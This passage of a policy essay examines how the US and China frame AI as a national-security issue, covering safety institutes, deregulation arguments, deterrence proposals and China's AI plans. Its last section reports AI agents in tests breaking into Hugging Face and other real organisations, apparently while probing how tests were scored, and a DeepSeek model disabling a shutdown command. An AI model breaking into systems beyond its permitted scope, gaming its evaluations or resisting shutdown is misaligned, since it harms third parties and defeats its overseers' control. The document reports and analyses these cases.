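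### From a Manhattan Project to a science programme

On 19 November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, which would have been the most dramatic step toward handling AI as national security. The executive branch could have signed long contracts with AI and cloud companies, and the defence secretary would have given their supplies the highest national priority. The commission's reason was rivalry with China. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, replied the next day that China hawks were manufacturing an arms race.

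Congress did not create the programme. On 24 November 2025, Donald Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order describes America as being in a race for global technology dominance, but the mission's main purpose is to use AI for scientific research in fields such as energy and medicine, rather than to build artificial general intelligence.

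The order told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training and using AI models. Trump gave officials 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The order included no new money, which only Congress can appropriate. The department also makes America's nuclear weapons, and the order requires it to vet users and protect classified work. Universities and companies can still take part, so the programme combines security controls with fairly ordinary science policy.

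### Safety institutes change their names

In February 2025, governments met in Paris for the third in a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and warned about authoritarian regimes. The British government said it refused because the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

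The refusals changed no rules or budgets, since the statement was not binding. It also contained little about catastrophic risks, so someone could have refused to sign because it was too weak on safety. Some contact between American and Chinese researchers continued. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting in March 2026 at which scholars at Fudan University and researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum compared their countries' rules. But the two governments were not coordinating regulation, standards or enforcement, according to the same account.

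Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer links with defence scientists.

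Kyle cited danger more than rivalry, although he also presented the change as good for economic growth. He insisted that the institute's work would not change, and it mostly did not, though the new name suggested a much bigger shift. The institute stayed in the civilian technology department, kept testing companies' models and publishing results, and in July 2025 announced a £15 million international fund for research on keeping AI under control.

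The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that such restrictions would no longer hold innovators back. CAISI would test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, look for security flaws in foreign AI, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

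CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department and kept making voluntary testing agreements with companies. Its turn towards security had begun under Joe Biden, when the institute set up a group in November 2024 to test AI for national-security risks with officials from the Defense and Energy departments, among others. Lutnick's changes added the task of evaluating rival countries' AI. In September 2025 CAISI reported that AI agents using a DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions. This was useful safety information for anyone thinking of using DeepSeek, but Lutnick announced it as proof that American AI dominates.

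The AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined the two reasons even more closely. Its first sentence says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance", and it recommends removing rules that slow companies down. It asks agencies to consider a U.S. state's AI regulations when awarding some federal funding. But it also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI, tests for biological and cyber dangers, and tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Officials still had to fund and carry out the plan's more than 90 recommended actions.

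In these cases the civilian departments kept their institutions but gave them more security work. This fits the Paris School's account, in which routine decisions gradually turn an issue into a security matter. Purchasing also fits this account. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whereas Congress had given the American safety institute at most $10 million for 2024. Trump did not put an intelligence official in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force until October 2026, and the accord AI companies signed with him the week before was voluntary.

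The six cases offer little evidence that warnings of danger caused the transfer. American officials mostly cited rivalry, and most of their decisions followed a change of government. Kyle did cite danger, but Britain did not begin a race as a result.

### How deregulation might spread

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks that treating AI as a national contest leaves everyone less safe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how a country that fears losing drops a safety rule to gain speed. Its rival, worried about falling behind, then relaxes its own rules. Both end up with fewer safeguards, and neither gains a lasting lead. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country tries to win first and make AI safe afterwards.

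Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if the country can keep its lead. In January 2024, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in a popular ranking based on users' preferences. By February 2025, the gap was 1.7%, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI. A country that gave up safety rules to get ahead could soon lose its lead and still face the dangers those rules were meant to reduce.

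For dropping safety rules to help, the rules must also cause long delays. Abiri doubts that they do, and points to American drug regulation. The median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before a reform in 1992 and about 9.9 months in recent years, while approvals rose. But the reform let the regulator charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. The evidence compares a well-funded regulator with a poorly funded one, so it doesn't show that drug companies would be slower with no regulator. Some of his other evidence is less relevant. A survey he cites in support of AI regulation asked investors about digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies.

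China's rules are a better test because American politicians use China as the reason to deregulate. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, but they kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri cites a report that the rules delayed a chatbot from Baidu by about six months, and writes that most leading Chinese models later passed the review within weeks. Whether the reviews are slow or fast, the fact that China regulates AI weakens the argument that the United States must not.

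Finally, arriving first must make a country safer on balance. Abiri argues that removing safeguards would spread tools for propaganda and cyberattacks in the near term, then help people make biological weapons, and eventually encourage governments to use systems nobody can control. His argument is persuasive for weapons anyone could use, since an American lead would not stop a terrorist with an American model. It is weaker for capabilities only a government could afford, because being first might deter an attack.

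Abiri's evidence is in tension with his title. If safety rules slow AI development only slightly, a country can keep them whatever its rival does, so politicians who drop them are making a mistake rather than being trapped by competition. They are trapped only if the rules slow development substantially or if they wrongly believe that the rules do. American officials and companies clearly use China as an argument against regulation, but it is harder to show that one country's deregulation caused another's. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI in the same week that Vance criticized regulation in Paris, but it said it did so because its members could not agree on the proposal.

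### How much risk people accept

Treating AI as a national security matter could also lower safety standards, even if no rules are repealed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr thought experts should estimate a technology's risks but society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

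Engineers turn limits like this into requirements for particular machines. Suppose a safety system has to shut down a reactor when it overheats. At the strictest of the four levels that Khlaaf and Myers West list, it may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the weakest, up to one time in ten. The company must then produce a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that its machine meets the requirement in the place where people will use it.

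Nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety researchers have set their own standards instead, and that the supposed race with China gives them a reason to accept more risk. They also object to how these groups use the word "safety". An AI company may call a model safe because it performs well on general tests of dangerous abilities, but those results are little evidence of whether the model will mistake a bus for a missile launcher when an army uses it to choose targets. An official who reads the term "safety case" could think the company has met a much stricter standard.

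Khlaaf and Myers West cite the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied how to evaluate generative AI for military use. The Pentagon closed it and set up a group for rapid experimentation, and few details about testing are public. They also quote Vance, who said in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

Their evidence shows that limits are missing and that people use safety terms loosely, but not that accepted risk has fallen, which would require comparing what the military approved before and after it began to worry about a race. They also dismiss as speculative the fear that an AI system might act against its operators, and that dismissal can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a danger that an engineer would have missed by assuming that only ordinary malfunctions mattered.

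### The case for security handling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had started an AI investment firm, made the best-known case for a government AI project in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought AI that could do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027, and that such systems could then improve AI so quickly that a country a few months ahead might gain a decisive military advantage. He also thought AI companies protected their secrets so badly that China could steal whatever it needed. He concluded that the US government would have to take charge of the work and keep it secret.

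Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control of AI seriously and used it as a reason to extend America's lead. A country a year or two ahead can stop for some months to work on safety, but a country only a month or two ahead can't risk it. This reasoning agrees with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but the plan requires the leader to use its advantage for safety, and American politicians have more often cited the race as a reason to remove safety rules.

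Aschenbrenner and Abiri also draw opposite lessons from the small gap between American and Chinese models. Abiri thinks it means nobody can keep a lead, while Aschenbrenner could reply that a lead would last longer if companies guarded their work. Theft is a problem. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. But DeepSeek published many of its methods and built on research that was already public, so better security would probably have slowed it only a little.

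Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, and Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that China would notice it and might attack it. They wanted the United States to rely on deterrence, keep dangerous models and advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states, and strengthen its economy and armed forces with AI.

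Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their deterrence proposal *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. Under it, any state that tries to dominate the others with superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could start with spying and cyberattacks that quietly spoil a model's training, and bomb the state's data centres if that failed. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the conditions for this kind of deterrence largely exist already, because data centres are large and hard to hide.

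The threat of sabotage deters a government from racing only if sabotage is likely to work and the government loses a lot when its project is stopped. The worked example in the discussion of danger and power shows why. The prize was 30 and the expected damage from a disaster was 20, so a state that raced alone gained 10. Suppose its rival has a 60% chance of stopping the project, and that a stopped project brings neither a prize nor a disaster. Racing alone is then worth 4, which is still better than holding back. If the state also loses 5 on the data centres whether or not the project succeeds, racing alone is worth −1, and the state holds back.

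The proposal has some historical support. An American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, which became public in 2010, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran later built many more. An AI project would also be harder to judge from outside, because an attacker would have to know which training run mattered and act before it finished. If China bombed a data centre in Virginia, the United States might well treat it as the start of a war. Katzke and Futerman consider the danger of such attacks a reason to avoid racing, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope it will deter countries from racing.

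### Reporting, secrets and tests

The most practical argument for handling AI as national security is that companies and civilian regulators cannot do everything themselves. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways to steal a model and argues that companies would need help from national-security agencies to resist the most capable foreign spies. Governments can also restrict exports. The Biden administration's diffusion rule, since abandoned, would have controlled exports of some model weights for the first time.

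Security agencies also have knowledge that companies may not have. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, on a filter to separate dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations or medicine. Anthropic reported that the filter sorted about 96% of test conversations correctly. No private company could have checked it equally well, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. But if every error was a dangerous conversation that went undetected, the filter would meet only the weakest of the four engineering levels that Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

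The need to make companies report what they have built is a weaker reason to involve security agencies, because a legislature can give a civilian body the power to demand reports. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency-services office. A requirement set by law may also outlast a change of president. Biden's reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

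A government could use intelligence agencies to protect model weights and nuclear secrets while leaving safety standards to civilian regulators. But security agencies prefer to keep their findings secret. If a classified test showed that a popular model could help someone build a weapon, officials could warn the company but might not tell the public or a foreign government that had the same model. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that this combination of military and corporate secrecy would leave outsiders unable to check the quality of the tests.

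## How China reads American alarm

A foreign government that cannot see the results of secret American tests has to guess what the Americans are building and why. Suppose the Pentagon trains an AI agent to find software flaws so that it can repair its own networks. A Chinese general who hears about the agent knows that it could find flaws in his networks too, and he orders one like it. The Pentagon then learns about the Chinese agent and wants a better one, so both sides now have more to fear even though neither planned to attack.

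This is the *security dilemma*, and the last step in the claim about AI depends on it. In 1978 the American scholar Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attackers have an advantage over defenders and nobody can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. An outsider can't tell whether an AI agent that finds software flaws is meant for defence or attack. It is less clear whether such an agent favours the attacker. R. David Edelman, a cyber diplomat under President Obama, suggested in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’* (2026) that AI could give defenders a major advantage, because so many organisations run bad software and have no expert to fix it.

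### When firmness provokes and when it deters

In a 1976 book on how leaders misperceive each other, Jervis contrasted two accounts of how states end up in conflict. In the *spiral model*, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility, so firmness by one provokes the other. People often describe Europe before 1914 this way. In the *deterrence model*, one state wants to expand and will do so unless others look strong, so weakness invites attack, as it did when Britain and France gave way to Hitler at Munich in 1938. A government that picks the wrong model makes matters worse, because concessions encourage an aggressor and threats drive a frightened state to arm.

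American officials can't know which model applies without knowing what Chinese leaders want and what they would do if the United States held back. Officials can't infer this from China's purchases of AI chips, since a government would buy chips whether it feared an American attack or planned one of its own. Jervis also noticed that leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume that everyone else knows it too, so they take a rival's arming as proof of aggression.

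Officials may choose firmness even if they think the rival is probably harmless. Suppose that tightening export controls does the United States 10 units of harm if China only wants to be safe, because it starts a needless contest, and none if China is aggressive. Leaving the controls alone does 30 units of harm if China is aggressive and none otherwise. If *p* is the chance that China is aggressive, the expected harm is 10(1 − *p*) from tightening and 30*p* from leaving the controls alone, so tightening is better whenever *p* is above 25%. An official who thinks there is a 70% chance that China is harmless would still tighten. If a Chinese official reasons the same way about America, two peaceful governments end up in a contest.

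Better information could lower p, but AI makes it hard to get. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, uses the term *dual-use distinguishability* for how easily a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. Chinese leaders have made the two harder to distinguish by promoting military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing research and resources between companies and the armed forces. Chinese officials have a similar problem judging American AI, since the Pentagon buys from the same companies that sell chatbots to the public.

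### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

The best-known case of American progress alarming China is AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game people in China have played for more than 2,500 years. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player and the best in the world. The authorities in Beijing blocked live coverage of his defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, released a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

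Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, made the story famous in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment and pointed out that China released its national AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. He wrote that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the 2016 match, but admitted that the excitement did not quite rival the American reaction to Sputnik.

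The claim that the Go defeats influenced the plan has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* and a 2017 article on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank, both repeat it, but they rely on the same two unnamed professors, who had advised the Chinese government and spoke to The New York Times. Axios also relied on the Times.

The professors could be right about AlphaGo's influence, but much of the government's work on AI had begun before the match against Ke Jie. Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, reports in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020) that 14 provinces had issued 20 AI plans by the end of 2016.

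| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Ten provinces issue 11 AI plans |
| February 2016 | Guangdong announces a plan for intelligent manufacturing |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four central bodies issue a three-year AI plan |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council releases the national plan |

Zeng concludes that Beijing mostly took up what the provinces had started. His count may exaggerate this slightly, because officials used the term "AI" loosely and a plan to automate factories is very different from a plan to lead the world in research. But the research agenda also predates Ke Jie's defeat. Pan's *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) listed big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media intelligence, human-machine hybrids and autonomous systems as the next stage of AI. The State Council's plan named nearly the same technologies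 the following year, and Pan then became head of the plan's advisory committee, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.

Chinese officials had their own reasons for wanting an AI plan. In *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) thought that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, was behind it. The ministry gained an office to promote the plan. Rogier Creemers compared the document to a list for Santa, as it contained little about how to achieve its goals. He also said it was not a moonshot, because a moonshot has one clear goal. The Chinese government wanted AI to improve its army, but also to limit the cost of elderly care and reduce urban traffic congestion.

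AlphaGo probably gave a good argument to people who already wanted a national plan, and may have brought the plan forward. Investment followed, and China's share of the world's equity investment in AI reached 48% in 2017, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation, but Zeng reports that total financing for Chinese AI fell by about 35% in 2019.

 

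AlphaGo was a race signal, but nobody involved had warned that it was dangerous. Like DeepSeek's R1, it can show only how a government reacts to a rival's success, not to a rival's fear.

### Who declares AI a security matter in China

China's leaders do not need votes in the way Nixon did when he asked Congress to treat drugs as an emergency, but they do need people to act. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that the central government presents AI as a security issue to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Zeng thinks this language is more persuasive because of old anxieties about falling behind in technology, the Communist Party's concern for its own survival, and tension with other great powers.

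His earlier article helps explain why Beijing has to persuade anyone. Local governments are responsible for most economic growth and can reinterpret or ignore instructions from the centre, so central leaders rely on broad slogans. Xi Jinping called AI a strategic handhold in global competition and said China must keep the core technologies in its own hands. Provincial officials then offered AI companies subsidies, tax benefits and cheap rent, often by relabelling existing plans.

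Security language can evidently attract a lot of money without producing much AI. Eleven provinces promised core AI industries worth a combined 344 billion yuan by 2020, although the national target was 150 billion. One widely cited estimate put the industry's actual value in 2019 at 57 billion. Companies also relabelled themselves as AI firms, and Zeng cites a Deloitte report that 90% or even 99% of China's AI companies were fake.

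These subsidies are more like the American education spending of 1958 than like secrecy or martial law, so a strict reader might again doubt that they count as exceptional measures. Zeng worries that the language persuades its domestic audience too well, and that a nationalistic, inward-looking policy will damage an industry that has gained a great deal from foreign research and capital.

*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Chinese officials fear both falling behind the United States and what a chatbot might tell Chinese citizens. Their alarm led to both restraint and competition, as they regulated generative AI to keep order at home and sped up development of China's own systems. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the Americans, and Zeng describes the whole sequence as a security dilemma.

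### Slowing down as containment

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, replied that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. An article in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, attributed both positions to a desire to contain China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik republished it as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

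Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the newspaper that American officials wanted to preserve their country's technological hegemony and that companies used talk of slowing down to hold competitors back. "No company will actually slow down," he said. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

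People who worry about emergency warnings expect a rival who hears that AI is dangerous to conclude that it is powerful. Ma and Li instead concluded that the people giving the warnings were insincere. A government that agreed would have no reason to slow down, but no new reason to speed up either.

Their suspicion had some basis. In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Someone in Beijing could reasonably conclude that this kind of slowdown would affect China more. But Amodei's fear could still have been sincere, since a person can believe that AI is dangerous and also want his own country to stay ahead.

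It is harder to defend a reading that no American statement could contradict. If "slow down" and "do not stop" both mean containment, nothing the Americans say about speed can reassure anyone. Chinese sources have read export policy in a similar way. Xinhuanet presented the chip controls as a failed blockade. When Washington began to allow some sales, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai called this a compromise rather than a softening, because the Americans still wanted to stop China from catching up. The centre may well be right, but discounting a rival's concessions in this way is an old habit. In the 1950s John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, distrusted the Soviet Union so deeply that he took little comfort when it cut its army, saying he would rather have the soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs.

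The Global Times chose which experts to quote and published their remarks as Xi arrived in Washington for talks with Donald Trump, so the article is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe in private. A day later, the two governments agreed to hold further talks on AI. Chinese scholars also disagree with one another. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says that AI can cause harm no country can manage alone and that safety should be part of high-level talks with the United States.

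Dong Ting, of the same centre, takes a position between these two in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk* (2025), arguing that warnings fail to unite countries because each country defines the risk to suit itself. Americans emphasise existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes American companies essential partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics, where they have regulatory experience. Dong applies the argument to China too, saying that it challenges Western dominance when it calls safety a global public good. Dong still wants solid technical research and practical safeguards, whoever defines the risk.

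People in China also hear American talk of an AI race. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that if Chinese leaders believed that losing the race meant permanent subjugation, they would logically try to catch up or to stop AI development. In the worked example about danger and power, such talk raises L, the loss from being left behind.

### Whether China is in the same race

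China and the United States may not want the same thing from AI, though the argument so far assumes they do. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says that Chinese leaders are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, but they are mostly not trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence. The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, reaches the same conclusion.

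The best evidence is the Chinese government's AI Plus plan of August 2025, which aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Azerbaijani news site Minval, summarising an argument from the American magazine Foreign Policy, notes that nobody is quite sure what these percentages measure. In January 2026 the government added targets of 1,000 industrial AI agents and 1,000 model companies by 2027. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in a year, more than the rest of the world combined. On this view, Americans who focus on benchmark scores are measuring the wrong thing, as they did with the missile gap.

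But a country that can't buy enough advanced chips would probably emphasise adoption whatever it wanted in the long run. Chinese companies have also stayed close to the frontier. Shen, in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, cites an estimate in June 2026 that they were only 100 days behind. Edelman thinks the idea of a race is more deeply built into Chinese policy than into American policy, where he thinks politicians often use it to justify decisions they have already made.

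States can also compete over the adoption of AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges China to use cheap open models to win commercial and political influence in other countries. An American government that cared about those markets would have reason to respond, even if China never built a superintelligence.

The strongest evidence that American policy has made China hurry is in chips. Chan says export controls are slowing the training of Chinese models now, but have also pushed Chinese officials and companies to try to reproduce almost the entire chip industry at home, which no single country has done. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The last two rounds followed major American restrictions and were 47% and 69% larger than the rounds before them. When Trump let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again in 2025, Chinese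 officials discouraged companies from buying it.

However, the first round came years before those restrictions, so China would have invested heavily anyway. Edelman asks whether the United States created a "self-fulfilling prophecy" by strengthening the nationalists in Beijing, and admits that we may never know. Export controls are also restrictions rather than warnings, and American officials justified those of 2022 mainly by what the Chinese military might do with AI. The chip fund therefore supports the idea that security measures provoke a response, but gives little evidence of whether talk of dangerous AI does.

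### China's own warnings

Chinese leaders also warn about AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to stay under human control, for tests matched to a system's level of risk, and for discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern the technology. In February 2025 the government added a mention of AI safety to its national emergency plan, which also covers earthquakes and epidemics. In April Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

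This treats AI as a hazard and names no enemy, so it is a good example of risk-based framing inside an emergency system. The government still issued AI Plus six months later. Chinese officials seem to see no contradiction between preparing for accidents and deploying AI widely.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes computer scientists at Peking University who think that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. It also quotes a Chinese standards committee that told companies to watch for models able to deceive people or copy themselves. But Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection cannot show how common these views are. The committee's idea of safety also includes protecting the Party. It told companies to suspend users who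 enter three forbidden prompts in a row, and its list of dangers includes content that violates socialist values.

At least one company has acted on a warning. In August 2026 Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities, according to Minval. After the release, developers downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times, and within days one of them had published a version without its safeguards.

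A sceptic would say that China's proposals abroad are bids for influence. Vuori describes a state's appeal to the security of humanity as a "power-play" for the position of a major power, and says it can fail if other states ignore it. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. A year later, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that Beijing was building a rival governance body and showed no sign of wanting to slow down, while more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies were asking Washington to help control the pace of the AI race.

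The content of the proposals also fits this reading. In his initiative, Xi calls for AI technology to be open source and for no country to be left behind. Those principles appeal to poorer countries, help Chinese companies that give their models away, and make American export controls look unfair. The domestic emergency plan is harder to explain as diplomacy, since its main readers are Chinese officials.

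China's record on military AI is mixed. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025). Neither gave up much by agreeing, because generals rarely want to hand that decision to a machine. China had refused two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, to sign a broader statement on the responsible military use of AI, although it was not legally binding.

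## How governments responded when AI agents attacked real systems

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. This attack and the other incidents that American companies disclosed over the following months are a better test than Sputnik or DeepSeek's R1 of the claim that emergency warnings about AI can speed up competition between states, because they did not involve a rival's success.

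### What the companies disclosed

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. It thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It reported a fourth case in September.

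Another case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), describes the target as a government data portal. Bernie Sanders, citing an Australian case in the Senate, described the target as the country's healthcare system. Both descriptions may be fair, but the second makes people think of hospitals, which helps someone who wants to declare an emergency.

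Chinese models have misbehaved too. In October a group of investigators with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent said it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from tests of other companies' models. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety start-up, found that a DeepSeek model sometimes disabled a shutdown command to keep working.

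Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are scared of revealing anything that might hurt their reputation. If he is right, most danger signals come from the United States partly because American companies publish more of them. A foreign official who counted incidents could then overestimate how reckless and how far ahead the Americans are.

### Appeals to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees, treated the speed of the race as the problem and asked Washington to help control it. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his own appeal, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI systems were starting to help improve themselves across the industry, and called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit the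 evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

On 23 September, Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council and, according to the Associated Press, told it that AI could endanger everyone. The Council can adopt measures that bind states, which makes it the closest thing to a world legislature on security. But the United States and China can each veto those measures, so any binding response needs the consent of the two governments that are competing.

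All of these are attempts at macrosecuritization, with humanity as the thing to be protected. But Amodei's request for tighter chip controls also served a national purpose, so a president could accept only that part of his advice and intensify the race with China.

Donald Trump at first dismissed calls to regulate AI. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports him saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". He had also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes Trump telling the audience that AI would not take over the world. He added that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want to see AI happen, and that these people "could also be China". Some Chinese commentators, meanwhile, suspected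 that a slowdown was an American plot.

The warnings continued into the autumn. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay arguing that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Wang had told Trump in a January 2025 newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded to the essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither she nor Wang asked for a faster American programme.

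### What governments did

The table covers the main actions by the American and Chinese governments between late September and late November. Leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, met in Shenzhen, China, on 18 and 19 November.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Threat they named | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | US and Chinese governments | Agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Incidents and unspecified risks | Cooperative |
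| 29 September | Trump and six technology companies | Signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors | No foreign one; weak controls inside companies (implied) | Neither |
| 4 October | Trump | Named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a Super Intelligence Force | Unclear | Neither so far |
| 16 November | US Commerce Department | Tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad | Chinese access to advanced computing | Competitive |
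| 19 November | Xi Jinping, meeting Trump | Urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety | Security risks and loss of human control | Cooperative |
| 19 November | Trump, addressing APEC | Promised to block global AI rules | "Globalist regulation" | Neither |
| 20 November | Scott Bessent, US treasury secretary | Reported an understanding with China that humans will take part in major military decisions | AI that acts on its own in war | Cooperative |
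| 20 November | Trump | Announced future "joint guardrails" with China | AI that "may be too super" | Cooperative |
| 20 November | Trump | Said American companies could not build data centres abroad | Other countries attracting the industry | Competitive |

Most of the cooperative entries are promises, while the chip limits changed what companies could do. Simply counting entries would therefore overstate how friendly the two governments were.

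A few of the classifications are debatable. The accord asked companies for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it, and Trump vowed the same day never to stifle AI. The accord involved no foreign cooperation and no attempt to develop AI faster. The Super Intelligence Force fits the expectation that security bodies take over, since an intelligence chief runs it. But what the force does matters more than who runs it, and the chief could use it to investigate companies' accidents or to watch Chinese laboratories.

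Refusing global rules does not itself change the pace of AI development. Trump's promise to block them could also count as competitive, though, because he boasted in the same speech that the United States led the world in AI.

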